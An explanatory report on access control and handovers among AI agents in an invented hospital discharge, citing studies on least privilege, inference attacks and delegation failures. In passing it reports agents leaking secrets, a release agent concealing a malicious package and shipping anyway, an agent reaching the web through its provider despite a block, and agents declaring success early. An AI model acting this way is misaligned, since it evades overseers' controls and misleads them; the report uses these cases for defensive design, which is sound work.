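Some unowned tasks require a decision that no agent has the authority to make, so the only suitable remedy is to escalate them to a person. Escalation is also the slowest remedy, and staff who receive too many alerts may stop reading them carefully. An alert sent to "the clinical team" can leave the task without an owner, because everyone may assume that somebody else is handling it.

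The hospital could combine the remedies as follows:

1. If the table names an owner, the orchestrator sends the task there.
2. If not, and the task involves no clinical decision, the orchestrator offers it to the agent whose specification fits best. The agent can refuse with a reason.
3. If the task involves a clinical decision, or no agent has accepted it within ten minutes, the orchestrator sends it to the named physician, then to the deputy if the physician doesn't respond.
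4. Staff add recurring tasks to the table.

A report of bleeding skips this procedure, since the Patient-message agent already has an emergency rule for it.

### Checking twice on purpose

The coverage test still allows a useful second check of the medicines, if that check is specified as a separate task with its own owner. "Reconcile the medicines" belongs to the Medication agent, and "check the reconciled list against the original records" could belong to the pharmacist. The first task produces the list, and the second produces a note of any differences, which the physician settles.

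The instructions have to require the checker to open the original records. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source without being told to. An agent told only to "review the list" may well approve it because it seems plausible.

A second check is also worth much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each check misses 5 percent of interactions. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05). If they always miss the same interactions, the combined rate stays at 5 percent.

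Two copies of one language model are probably closer to the second case. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model can share blind spots, which can make their agreement look like confirmation. Different models may also share blind spots, because developers train them on overlapping text. A checker that sees the first answer may also go along with it.

For this patient, the pharmacist is therefore a better second checker than another agent, and should ideally compare the original records before seeing the Medication agent's list. That takes staff time, so the hospital might reserve it for high-risk medicines such as warfarin. For other medicines, a second agent running on a different model could do the check, after a trial on old cases to measure how often it catches errors the first agent missed.

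## Deciding which agent may see which information

Once every task has an owner, the hospital can work out what information each agent needs. The Scheduling agent only has to book a blood test, which doesn't require the reason for the patient's hospital stay. Connecting it to the whole chart would be less work for the developers, but then one careless message could reveal anything in the chart.

The alternative is least privilege, which means that each person or program gets only the access its work requires. The usual reference is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. Studies of language-model agents still cite it, including *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). For one agent, the hospital can write the rule like this:

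access = need(task 1) ∪ need(task 2) ∪ … ∪ need(task n)

Tasks 1 to n are the ones the agent owns. Need(task) lists what the agent must be able to do with data to complete that task, such as reading the medicine lists, and ∪ combines the Need lists for all n tasks into one. A small contribution to someone else's task also counts as a task. For example, the Results agent owns "forward the culture result" even though the physician owns the treatment decision.

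Developers often give agents far more than this. Agents are useful because they are flexible, and according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), that tempts developers to provide a wide range of tools and logins at the start. The paper applies least privilege at five levels:

- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool the agent has chosen
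- what the request contains, such as the patient or the recipient
- how much data comes back to the model
- how much authority the agent passes on to another agent

### The hospital access table

The table below applies the rule to the five invented agents. R means the agent can read the data, W means it can write or change the data, and D means it can disclose the data to the recipients named. Disclosure needs a separate rule because an agent that has read a fact can repeat it in any message it sends.

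| Data | Records agent | Medication agent | Results agent | Scheduling agent | Patient-message agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chart notes | R | None | None | None | None |
| Summary of the stay | R, W, D to physician | None | None | None | None |
| Medicine lists | R, W (admission list only), D to Medication agent | R, W (reconciled list only), D to Records agent, pharmacist and physician | None | None | None |
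| Laboratory tests | R (finished results) | None | R, D to physician | R (test type and deadline) | None |
| Appointments | None | None | None | R, W, D to Patient-message agent | R, D to patient |
| Signed discharge plan | None | None | None | None | R (without doses), D to patient |
| Patient's messages | None | R (answers to its own questions) | None | None | R, D to pharmacist, physician and Medication agent |
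| Restricted psychiatric notes | None | None | None | None | None |

The Scheduling agent can book the blood test from the instruction "clotting test, by Thursday". It doesn't need to know about the interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic, even though the date depends on it. The instruction still suggests that the patient takes a blood thinner, but the agent can't book a test without knowing which test it is.

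The Patient-message agent isn't allowed to state a dose, so the hospital can give it a copy of the signed plan without the doses. The agent might still invent a dose, so the hospital has to keep checking its outgoing messages.

Some agents can do their work with a link instead of the data. For example, the Results agent can forward the culture result with links to the medicine list and the patient's phone number. The physician opens the links with their own login, so the agent never reads the list or the number.

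### Roles, attributes and settings

The simplest way to enforce the table is role-based access control, which attaches permissions to a role. Every agent with the Medication role can read medicine lists, and no agent with the Scheduling role can. This is easy to set up and review, but it would let the Medication agent read the medicine list of every patient in the hospital.

Attribute-based access control adds conditions about the patient, the purpose and the time. For example:

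The Medication agent can read a patient's medicine lists if it is working on that patient's discharge and the discharge is still open.

The software should take the purpose from the task the orchestrator assigned, because an agent could claim any purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes PAuth, a system that works out an agent's access limits from a plain-language description of its task. The paper warns that such descriptions can be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt could request broader access than the user intended. The hospital knows its eight main tasks in advance, so staff can write those limits themselves.

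Both kinds of rule control who can open a piece of data, but neither settles whether it is right to pass the data on. The principle of contextual integrity addresses that question. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) credits it to Nissenbaum (2004). Under this principle, information should move only in ways that fit the setting it came from. Whether a transfer fits depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it is and on what terms the person shared it.

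Suppose the patient tells a doctor in confidence about a divorce, and the doctor mentions it in an ordinary chart note. The Records agent has permission to read the note and to write the summary that goes to the family doctor. It could include the divorce in the summary without exceeding its permissions, but the patient would probably object. Software can't easily judge whether a patient would object, so staff should make that judgement when they decide what each agent may disclose.

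### An antidepressant in a restricted note

Suppose the patient also takes an antidepressant that raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin. The case assumes this interaction, as it does for the antibiotic. The only record of the prescription is in a psychiatrist's note that none of the five agents can read. The Medication agent does its job properly but misses the interaction because its medication list is incomplete.

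Letting the Medication agent read the note would solve this, but it would also expose everything else the patient told the psychiatrist. It is better to give the agent only the medicine's name.

The hospital could release even less, such as a warning that an unnamed medicine interacts with warfarin. But the pharmacist needs the medicine's name to judge how serious the interaction is and whether the medicine also interacts with the antibiotic.

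The Medication agent can't request the name of a medicine it doesn't know about, so the release has to happen automatically. When a patient is admitted, a separate program could search the restricted notes for medicines and pass on only names that appear in the hospital's drug dictionary. Even if the program uses a language model, no sentence from the notes can get through. The program may still pick up a medicine that the patient stopped years ago, so the pharmacist should confirm each name with the psychiatrist or the patient. A simpler remedy is for psychiatrists to enter prescriptions in the shared medicine list.

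The drug's name may also lead a reader to guess that the patient has depression. The Medication agent's list goes into the summary for the family doctor, who needs the name to prescribe safely. The signed list also goes to the patient's phone, where a relative might see it. Before discharge, a nurse could ask whether the patient would prefer a paper copy.

### Instructions and access rules

A developer might leave the psychiatric notes readable and add "do not open psychiatric notes" to each prompt. An agent that follows this instruction could still receive part of a note if it searches the chart for "bleeding" and the search tool returns a passage from one. With an access rule, the software removes the passage before the model receives it.

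Agents also reveal information they have been clearly told to withhold. In their study of agents working for different organisations, Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a lease negotiation in which the seller's agent was told not to reveal its lowest acceptable price, $350,000. After the two sides had agreed, the agent sent a message confirming the terms and included its private analysis, which contained that price.

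The agent needed the price to negotiate, so blocking it from reading the price wouldn't have worked. Software could have searched its outgoing messages for "350000" instead. Shekkizhar and colleagues used a similar search to audit some of the conversations, counting private items that appeared word for word in messages.

Agents do sometimes follow their instructions. In another run, an engineer's agent needed a colleague's approval to release some software, and it chose not to create the approval file itself. It explained that an approval from the engineer who built the software would be worthless as a control. The agent judged well, but a hospital shouldn't depend on an agent's judgement when it can block the action.

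An instruction is more useful when an agent can choose among several permitted tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) includes a test condition with a prompt instructing agents to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions and, if a tool fails, to retry it or try another at the same level before moving to a more powerful one. If no task needs the more powerful tool, the hospital can remove it.

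### Where the software checks

An access rule works only if the software applies it everywhere that information can reach an agent. The hospital system has four such places.

In retrieval, a search tool finds passages in the records and adds them to the model's input. The software has to filter out restricted passages before the model receives them, because a passage can influence what the model writes even if the model is told to ignore it.

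When an agent calls a tool, the software can check both the tool and the details of the request. The Scheduling agent may have permission to book tests, but it shouldn't be able to book one for a patient whose case it isn't working on.

Shared memory is easier to overlook. If the agents share a notebook, the Records agent may write down something from the chart, and every other agent can read it. Each entry has to have the same access restrictions as the data it came from, even if an agent has rewritten or summarised that data.

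Agents also send each other information directly in messages, often more than the recipient needs. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that, even when nobody was attacking them, agents tended to paste raw files where one fact from them would have been enough. In one customer-records task, a legal agent needed to know what a customer had consented to. The marketing agent supplied this but added a private record key that served no purpose. In the market scenarios, buyers' agents routinely revealed their private spending policies to sellers, whichever type of message channel the researchers used.

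The researchers recommend building disclosure fields into the message format rather than changing the prompts. In the hospital, a message to the Scheduling agent could have one field for the test type and one for the deadline, with no free-text field where the Records agent could paste a chart.

A log of every check would help staff trace how a fact reached an agent. *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026) proposes a hospital system that checks every tool call, data access and message between agents against written policies and records each one. Its authors are executives of a company in this field, and the paper is more an example of a design than evidence that the design works.

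### An orchestrator that relays everything

A system can leak information even when every agent has the right permissions. The orchestrator combines the other agents' results, so developers may let it read all of them. If it then pastes the summary of the patient's stay into the Scheduling agent's instructions for context, the Scheduling agent receives information that the access table doesn't allow it to read. The software doesn't block this, because the Scheduling agent never requested the summary.

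The orchestrator can do most of its work without reading the other agents' results. When the Medication agent finishes an interaction check, for example, the orchestrator needs a completion notice and the location of the result, but not the result itself. The physician and the pharmacist can open the result with their own permissions.

Hiding everything from the orchestrator could stall the work, as happened to one team in Osama and colleagues' logic puzzle. A reasonable compromise is to give it descriptions of the information instead of the contents, such as "the Medication agent has the reconciled list, and the explanation to the patient depends on it".

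### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose the Scheduling agent asks the Records agent why the patient needs a blood test. The Records agent has permission to read the chart, so it looks up the reason and replies with the diagnosis. If the software checks only whether the Records agent can read the chart, it finds nothing wrong.

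Shekkizhar and colleagues mention confused deputies only in passing, but one of their runs includes an example, in which a service used its own web access for an agent that wasn't supposed to have any. The agents had to find out who had won the 2026 World Cup, and the researchers had blocked their access to the web. One agent could still reach OpenAI's servers because its own model ran there. It discovered that OpenAI's service would search the web on request, and the team got full marks.

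Teams are often set up so that one agent can use its permissions on behalf of others, so agents can't have a blanket rule against doing this. In some of the study's tasks, agents had to update a company's business records, and only the executor agent had the login. Teams scored 0.95 with an executor and 0.12 without one.

A common safeguard is to allow a request only if both agents have the permission:

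allowed = rights(Scheduling agent) ∩ rights(Records agent)

Suppose an agent may receive only information that both it and the agent answering it are allowed to read. The Scheduling agent can't read the chart, so it wouldn't get the diagnosis from the Records agent. But it also couldn't find out that the patient needs a wheelchair, which matters for the booking. The hospital should therefore check what the requester may receive, not only what it may read for itself. The Records agent could then disclose "wheelchair needed" but not the diagnosis. To apply this rule, the software has to keep track of who made the original request, even if the request passes through several agents.

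### Harmless pieces that reveal a secret

Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose an agent's request for a patient's note fails with the message "restricted note by Dr Lee", and the staff directory lists Dr Lee as a psychiatrist. Neither contains medical details about the patient, but together they reveal that the patient has received psychiatric care.

Patil and colleagues tested how well agents prevent someone from combining their answers to infer private information. In one of their examples, one agent has a table matching customer numbers to names, another has a list of purchases, and a third has a list of insurance claims. Someone who queries all three could learn that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and conclude that he is worried about his heart.

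The researchers wrote 119 scenarios of this kind with invented data. Each scenario had a sensitive question and a harmless one, and answering either required information from several agents. An attacking agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, queried the defending agents one at a time. It received a correct plan for finding the answer, so the results are close to the worst case in terms of how well an attacker can plan.

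The defending agents used three models and several defences. In the simplest, an agent reasoned step by step about each query. Other defences also gave the agent a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past queries. In the "theory of mind" defence, the agent also estimated what the questioner already knew and might be trying to find out. In "self-voting", one agent judged each query several times and refused if any vote was against answering. In the "collaborative" defence, the agents pooled their records of queries and answers, then voted, and refused if any agent voted against answering.

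Each cell gives the percentage of sensitive questions where the attacker failed, followed by the percentage of harmless questions that succeeded. Higher is better for both.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| With sensitive combinations and past queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
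| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Collaborative | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen and Gemini apparently didn't protect the secrets at all. The researchers' measure counts 31.1 percent of the attacks on Qwen as blocked, which means the attacker got the secret 68.9 percent of the time, exactly as often as harmless questions succeeded. The two Gemini figures also match. The attacker's failures were therefore probably ordinary mistakes that the measure counts as blocked attacks.

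The stronger defences clearly helped, although theory of mind made agents refuse more harmless questions. Patil and colleagues conclude that the collaborative defence gives the best balance. It has the highest average of the two percentages with Gemini, at 79.8, but self-voting is slightly ahead of it with Qwen (78.7 against 78.4), and the list and past queries are ahead with GPT-5 (78.0 against 77.2). These gaps are too small to choose between the defences, particularly as Qwen3-32B was the attacker, the judge and one of the defenders. Even in the best case, a system both blocked the sensitive question and answered the matching harmless one in only 61.8 percent of scenarios.

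GPT-5's results suggest a fairly simple approach for the hospital. Given a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past queries, the model blocked 92.1 percent of the sensitive questions and answered slightly more of the harmless ones than before. Where messages have fixed fields, ordinary software could do the same job by recording what each recipient has received and blocking the piece that would complete a sensitive combination. The software would protect only listed combinations. Its record would also need strict protection because, like the pooled records in the collaborative defence, it gathers the harmless pieces in one place.

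Staff can look for dangerous combinations before the system goes live. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes that businesses examine how permissions held by different agents could combine across departments. The hospital could list all the information each agent can receive from the others and have a privacy officer judge what it reveals when combined. In the example above, the hospital could change the error message to "restricted record" so that it omits the doctor's name.

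### When an agent sees too little

Stricter rules also have a drawback. Cemri and colleagues give an example from AppWorld, where a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent looked up the app's documentation, which stated that the username was the account's phone number, but it used the email address anyway and the login failed. It reported that the login details were wrong and asked for the correct ones, without mentioning the phone number. The supervisor didn't ask what was wrong with them, the logins kept failing, and the task failed.

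No access rule caused this failure, but a rule that is too strict could have the same effect. The supervisor needed only one fact from the documentation, that the username is a phone number. In the hospital, the Scheduling agent might book a test at a clinic with stairs because none of the fields it received recorded that the patient uses a wheelchair. When the hospital cuts a file down to a few facts, it has to check that the agent receiving them can still do its task.

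Cemri and colleagues point out that missing information can look the same whether an agent withheld it, ignored it or lost it in a long conversation. Access rules add another cause, so an agent should be able to distinguish "no record exists" from "you don't have access". Otherwise, the Medication agent could report that the patient takes no other medicines when it only lacks permission to see them. The message "restricted record, ask the pharmacist" would give the agent a next step without revealing the kind of record.

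### The minimum-necessary rule in US law

US law also limits access to health information. The privacy regulation under HIPAA requires a hospital to make "reasonable efforts" to limit the health information it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum necessary for the purpose, with an exception for treatment.

The regulation's requirements for using information within the hospital resemble the access table. The hospital must identify which people, or classes of people, in its workforce need health information for their duties. For each, it must specify the categories of information they need and any conditions on their access, then make reasonable efforts to keep them within those limits. Where the rule applies, the hospital may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it.

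The minimum-necessary rule doesn't apply to disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, or to a provider's requests for that purpose, according to guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), *Minimum Necessary Requirement*. A provider may disclose a complete medical record for treatment, according to HHS's published answers, *minimum necessary*. The rule also doesn't apply to information given to the patient, disclosures the patient has authorised or uses required by law.

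This exception covers disclosures and requests, but the regulation doesn't list a hospital's own use of information for treatment among the exceptions. HHS also states that hospitals must make reasonable efforts to limit access to workers who need the information for their roles. So the hospital could send the family doctor a full record, but it shouldn't assume that all five of its agents may read one just because they help with treatment.

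These provisions describe people in a workforce and don't mention AI agents, so a hospital would need legal advice on how they apply. Treating each agent as a class of worker with its own categories of data seems a cautious reading. If an outside company runs an agent that uses patients' data, the company would usually be a "business associate" under the regulation. Its contract must specify how it may use the information, and any subcontractor that handles the data must accept the same restrictions.

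### Testing the access rules

A system that blocked every request would stop every attack, but it would be useless. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends also measuring how often the rules refuse legitimate requests, how much they burden users and how much they slow the system down. According to the paper, researchers haven't agreed on standard criteria.

The rules can't depend on the model alone, because attacks can often make agents misuse their access. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), such attacks succeeded on average about 91 percent of the time with one agent design and 79 percent with another.

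One remedy is to narrow an agent's access at each step, since it rarely needs all of its permissions at once. AgenTRIM, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes, checks what each tool actually does, then offers the agent only the tools that suit the current step. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which outside text contains hostile instructions. But *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* points out that such work mostly examines agents individually. These tests could miss an orchestrator that relays everything, or a secret revealed only when several agents' answers are combined.

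The hospital should test the whole team of agents on invented patients. Staff could put a distinctive phrase in a restricted note and, after the run, search every message, memory entry and tool request for it. They should also search for paraphrases, because an agent may reveal the content in different words. They could also record every refused request and decide whether the agent needed the information. If the Scheduling agent repeatedly fails to find out whether a patient needs an interpreter, the hospital should add a field for that without giving the agent access to the full chart. The hospital could consider removing permissions that no agent used in any run, although some may exist for rare emergencies.

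## Handing work from one agent to another

The physician who signed the discharge is responsible for deciding what to do about the urine culture, and the access rules let the Results agent read laboratory tests. But the agent won't watch for this patient's culture until someone gives it that job. A complete handover transfers the information the receiver needs, the responsibility for doing the task and the authority to carry it out.

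### When only part of a task passes

In the invented case, the physician checks for the culture result while the patient is on the ward. At discharge, the physician wants the Results agent to take over this check. The handover can fail in several ways.

| What passes | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | A message to the agent mentions the pending culture | The agent knows about it but has no instruction to watch for it |
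| Information and responsibility | The agent must watch for the result, but its access to the patient's tests ends at discharge | The agent can't open the result |
| Information and authority | The agent can read the result and alert the physician, but each expects the other to check | Nobody checks |
| Responsibility and authority | The agent must "follow up pending tests" and has access, but doesn't know when the result is due | The agent can't tell that the result is late |

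Ending an agent's access at discharge is an easy mistake to make. The hospital's example access rule let the Medication agent read a patient's medicine lists only while the discharge was open. The same rule would end the Results agent's access shortly before the culture result arrived.

Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded a similar failure in their study of agents working for different organisations. A security agent had to review a software release but couldn't see the list of components, so it asked the release agent whether the release contained a particular malicious package. The release agent had private instructions to cover up the problem and declined to give details, so the security agent blocked the release. But the block was only a message, and the release agent shipped the software anyway. The security agent was responsible for the review but lacked the information to complete it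 and the authority to enforce its decision.

In a customer-service run from the same study, a coordinator asked a legal agent about a discount and received an approval with conditions, including a renewal cap of 7 percent. The coordinator never passed the approval to the agent in charge of the customer database. The final database entry didn't apply the conditions, and the team scored 0.55 out of 1.

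### Delegation and full transfer

An agent that delegates part of a task remains accountable for the whole task. If it transfers the task entirely, the receiving agent becomes accountable and the sender has no further role.

The hospital needs both to delegate tasks and to transfer them. The physician delegates the watching to the Results agent but still owns the task "act on the culture result". If the Results agent crashes, the physician still has to find out what the culture showed. When the physician goes off duty, the deputy takes over the whole task, including the decision. Each task still has one owner, because "watch for the result" and "act on the result" are separate tasks.

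Developers have to make the same choice when they use an agent framework, a toolkit for creating and connecting agents. In Microsoft's *Handoff Orchestration*, the agent that receives a handoff takes full ownership of the task. If an agent instead uses another agent as a tool, control returns to the first agent when the subtask is done. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends the tool arrangement when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer. In Docker's *Handoff Tool*, the agent that receives a handoff talks directly to the user, and a separate command delegates a subtask and collects the result.

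"Handoff" in these products therefore means nearly a full transfer. A developer who uses a handoff to pass the culture to the Results agent may leave no agent waiting for the answer.

### The steps of a handover

The hospital could use the following protocol for every handover:

1. **Offer.** The sender sends a record of the task. The sender still owns it.
2. **Check.** Software compares the record with the receiver's role specification and access rules. The role must include the task, and the rules must allow every action it needs.
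3. **Accept or refuse.** The receiver accepts, or refuses with a reason. Silence counts as a refusal.
4. **Read back.** The receiver repeats the critical facts from its own stored copy, and software compares them with the original records.
5. **Transfer.** Software changes the task's owner and turns on the receiver's access in a single operation, so that the task never has two owners or none.
6. **Close.** The receiver reports the outcome, and whoever needs it confirms having received it.
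7. **Return.** If any of these steps misses its deadline, the task goes to a named person.

When delegating, the physician hands over only the subtask. Software should do the check in step 2 because an agent trained to be helpful may accept work that its role excludes.

For the read-back, the agent should read from its stored copy, because a model can easily repeat a message that is still in its input even if it has never saved the deadline anywhere. The software should compare the answer with the laboratory's record, not with the offer, because if the offer names the wrong test, the agent's answer will name the wrong test too.

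Agents sometimes read information back without a rule that requires it. In one negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, a buyer's agent listed the terms it was about to file, including a monthly commitment of $7,900 and a 12 percent discount. It asked the seller's agent to point out any differences before filing, and the two records matched.

Agents are less reliable at waiting. In the same study, lead agents often filed their work before a colleague they had contacted had replied, and this became more common as teams grew. One lead agent had three specialists helping with a legal memorandum, and filed it while the specialist who held the expert report was still waiting for an answer from another specialist. The memorandum scored 0.95 even without the first specialist's assessment. When that specialist tried to deliver the assessment, the connection had closed, so it saved the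 document in a folder.

According to the researchers, current software for connecting agents can't distinguish a request still in progress from one that is stuck. The hospital could require an agent that needs more time to send a short progress report before its deadline. The deadline timer has to run outside the agent, in case the agent crashes. The orchestrator should also be unable to mark the discharge complete while a handover is unanswered, unless a named person has taken the task.

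An agent that receives work can still close the handover properly when the work fails. In another run, an agent updating a company's business system found that the software had cancelled part of a production order. The agent reported what had succeeded and what hadn't, suggested a repair and asked for confirmation before attempting it.

### The record for the pending culture

The patient in the invented case goes home on Monday at 14:00. The physician, here called Dr Shah, offers the Results agent this record.

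| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Watch for the urine culture result and send it to the deciding physician |
| Result awaited | Final report, which names the bacteria and the antibiotics that work against them. Send any preliminary report too |
| Sender and receiver | Dr Shah to the Results agent |
| Deadline | Send each report within 30 minutes of its release. If there is no final report by Wednesday at 17:00, alert the deciding physician |
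| Who decides | Dr Shah, or Dr Moreno when Dr Shah is off duty |
| Permitted actions | Read this patient's laboratory tests. Send the culture reports and alerts to the deciding physician, with links to the medicine list and the patient's phone number |
| Excluded actions | Interpret the result, recommend a treatment, contact the patient or pass the task to another agent |
| Source of authority | Discharge order signed by Dr Shah on Monday at 14:00 |
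| Expiry of authority | Friday at 17:00, or when the task closes, if that is sooner |
| Closing condition | The deciding physician confirms having read the final report |
| If a deadline passes | Return the task to Dr Shah, then to Dr Moreno after 30 minutes without an answer |

Several of the record's fields guard against failures that Shekkizhar and colleagues list. One such failure is "scope distortion", in which delegating a task drops, changes or broadens a limit on the original authority, such as a price ceiling or a required approval. Suppose Dr Shah sends the record through the orchestrator, which summarises it as "follow up the culture". The summary sounds accurate, but it omits the ban on recommending a treatment.

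Software can check that a delegated task stays within the original authority:

actions(delegated task) ⊆ actions(original authority)

expiry(delegated task) ≤ expiry(original authority)

Here ⊆ means that every action in the delegated task also appears in the original. The check would catch an orchestrator that added "contact the patient" to the permitted actions, but not one that left out the preliminary report, because that makes the task smaller. It is safer to have software copy the limits unchanged and let agents add notes only in a separate field.

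Agents in the study also acted on approvals that had lapsed. The software should check the expiry time whenever the Results agent acts, not just when it accepts the task. An authority can also expire too early. If it ends on Friday but the laboratory expects the final report on Saturday, the agent will have to stop before it can finish. When the authority expires, the task should go back to Dr Shah, who can renew the authority or check for the result personally.

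The same category covers agents that declare success before they have finished filing. The closing condition addresses this by keeping the task open until Dr Shah confirms having read the report, even if the Results agent reports that it has sent a message.

The source-of-authority field helps prevent lost provenance, where nobody can trace a finished action back through the delegation to the person who authorised it. Without this field, a reviewer might find the entry "culture forwarded" months later and not know who asked for it or whether the authority was still valid. The log should use the same task number throughout, from the signed order to Dr Shah's confirmation.

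The evidence on these failure modes is uneven. Shekkizhar and colleagues include excerpts from a run in which an agent filed too early, but they only define and briefly describe altered limits, expired approvals and lost provenance. The hospital should use the list to decide what to test, not to predict which failures will occur.

### What happens to one fact over five handovers

Small losses add up when a fact passes through many agents. Suppose that the culture's deadline passes through five handovers and that each one preserves it with probability 0.95. The chance that it survives all five is:

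0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Now suppose that a read-back catches and corrects 80 percent of the losses. The chance of losing the deadline at each handover falls from 0.05 to 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so the chance of keeping it rises to 0.99:

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

The deadline would be lost in about 23 of 100 such chains without the read-back and about 5 with it. The 0.95 and the 80 percent are illustrative, not measured.

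The calculation assumes that losses at different handovers are independent and that no later agent recovers a lost fact. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, uses the same formula to show why handovers need checks, but warns that real agents are not independent. Later agents build on what earlier ones produced, so an early error can grow.

Dependence can also make the simple figure too pessimistic. In an extreme case, every agent drops the same 5 percent of facts, perhaps those in footnotes, and always keeps the rest, so 95 percent survive all five handovers even without a read-back. But a read-back by an agent that drops the same facts might recover none of them.

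Reducing the number of handoffs often takes less work than checking each one. If the deadline is stored in one record and each agent opens that record, no agent has to relay it. The deadline then has to be copied correctly only once, which happens with probability 0.95 without a read-back and 0.99 with one. An error in that record would reach every agent, so the read-back matters most when someone creates the record.

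### Evidence from hospital shift changes

Doctors also lose information when they hand patients over. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested I-PASS, a structured programme to reduce this loss, with resident doctors (those still in specialist training) at nine hospitals with paediatric training programmes.

The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. In the synthesis, the doctor taking over restates the main points, much like a read-back. The programme also trained the residents in communication, had senior doctors observe their handovers and ran a campaign to keep the habit going.

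The researchers compared errors before and after the programme, across 10,740 admissions.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent. The small change in non-preventable harm was not statistically significant. That makes it less likely that the later patients were healthier, since healthier patients would probably have had less harm of both kinds. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, about the same as the 2.4 minutes before.

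This is good, though not conclusive, evidence that the whole programme helped. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, but the study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual over the same period, so other changes could have contributed. Because the hospitals introduced all parts of the programme together, the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the receiver's synthesis.

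The 23 percent improvement doesn't apply to software. Residents hand over in conversation, often when they are tired, whereas software can copy a deadline exactly at any hour. A message format also has no equivalent of the training and observation, which may have produced much of the improvement. Restating a plan correctly is reasonable evidence that a doctor has understood it, but weaker evidence for a language model, which can restate a plan fluently and then act differently.

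The hospital can still borrow the ideas of having the receiver restate the critical facts and planning for what might go wrong, and test both on its own agents. The line about a missing report on Wednesday is one such contingency plan.

### How A2A tracks a task

A2A, the open standard that agents use to publish their skills, also defines states for tasks that one agent sends another. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists nine, including a placeholder for an unknown state. These states cover only part of the hospital's protocol.

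| Step in the hospital's protocol | Closest A2A state | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Submitted | The receiver has acknowledged the task, but may not have checked it against its role |
| Accept | Working | The agent is already processing the task, with no separate state for acceptance |
| Refuse | Rejected | A close match, and the agent can also reject the task after starting |
| Ask for missing information | Input required | A close match |
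| Ask for missing authority | Authentication required | The task pauses, but the state itself grants nothing |
| Read back | None | Developers would have to add it |
| Close | Completed, failed or canceled | None of these shows that the physician has read the result |
| Return on timeout | None | The sender can cancel the task, but has to find the next owner itself |

An A2A task has fields for its identity, status, outputs and message history, but no dedicated field for an owner, a deadline or the expiry of authority. The hospital could record these in a general metadata field, but the developers on both sides would have to agree on what each entry means and write the software that enforces it.

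In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) explains that the A2A standard treats the receiving agent as opaque. The sender can see that agent's published description and the progress of the task, but not its tools, memory or plans. The hospital therefore can't rely on A2A to check a task against the receiver's role, and needs its own copy of each role specification.

The standard does let an agent pause a task to ask for a login or human approval it lacks. As Ghumare explains, the agent must not assume that a credential it receives during one pause also covers later messages about the same task. So if Dr Shah gives the Results agent access to one extra test, that access doesn't automatically extend to the next request.

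A culture that takes two days also needs different settings from a question that takes two seconds:

- By default, the sender's call waits until the task finishes or pauses. For the culture, the sender should set the call to return immediately.
- The sender can then ask for updates at intervals, keep a connection open or receive notifications. Notifications can arrive twice, so the software must not treat a repeated one as a new result.
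- The standard Python toolkit stores tasks in memory unless developers choose a database. With the default, a restart on Tuesday would erase the pending culture.
- A finished task can't be reopened. If the laboratory corrects its report after Dr Shah has closed the task, the hospital has to create a new task that refers to the old one.

### What a framework's handoff leaves out

Handoffs in agent frameworks are simpler still. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, the developer specifies which agents can hand work to which others, and the agents decide when to do it (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a similar mechanism, in which each possible handoff is a tool, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent", that the model calls to pass the work on.

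Limiting the routes between agents prevents some mistakes. If the Scheduling agent has no route to the Patient-message agent, it can't hand over a patient's question about a test result. But a route doesn't restrict which tasks are sent along it. The orchestrator could send the Results agent "choose a new antibiotic" by the same route as "watch for the culture". The Results agent can refuse a task by handing it back only if the developer has allowed handoffs in that direction.

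In OpenAI's toolkit, a handoff can include fields as well as the conversation. The developer defines the fields, such as the reason for an escalation, and the model has to fill them in when it calls the handoff tool. The hospital could require a task number, a deadline and the deciding physician. The model could fill these in incorrectly, so the software would still have to compare them with the signed order before the receiving agent starts work.

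### Checking handovers with fixed rules

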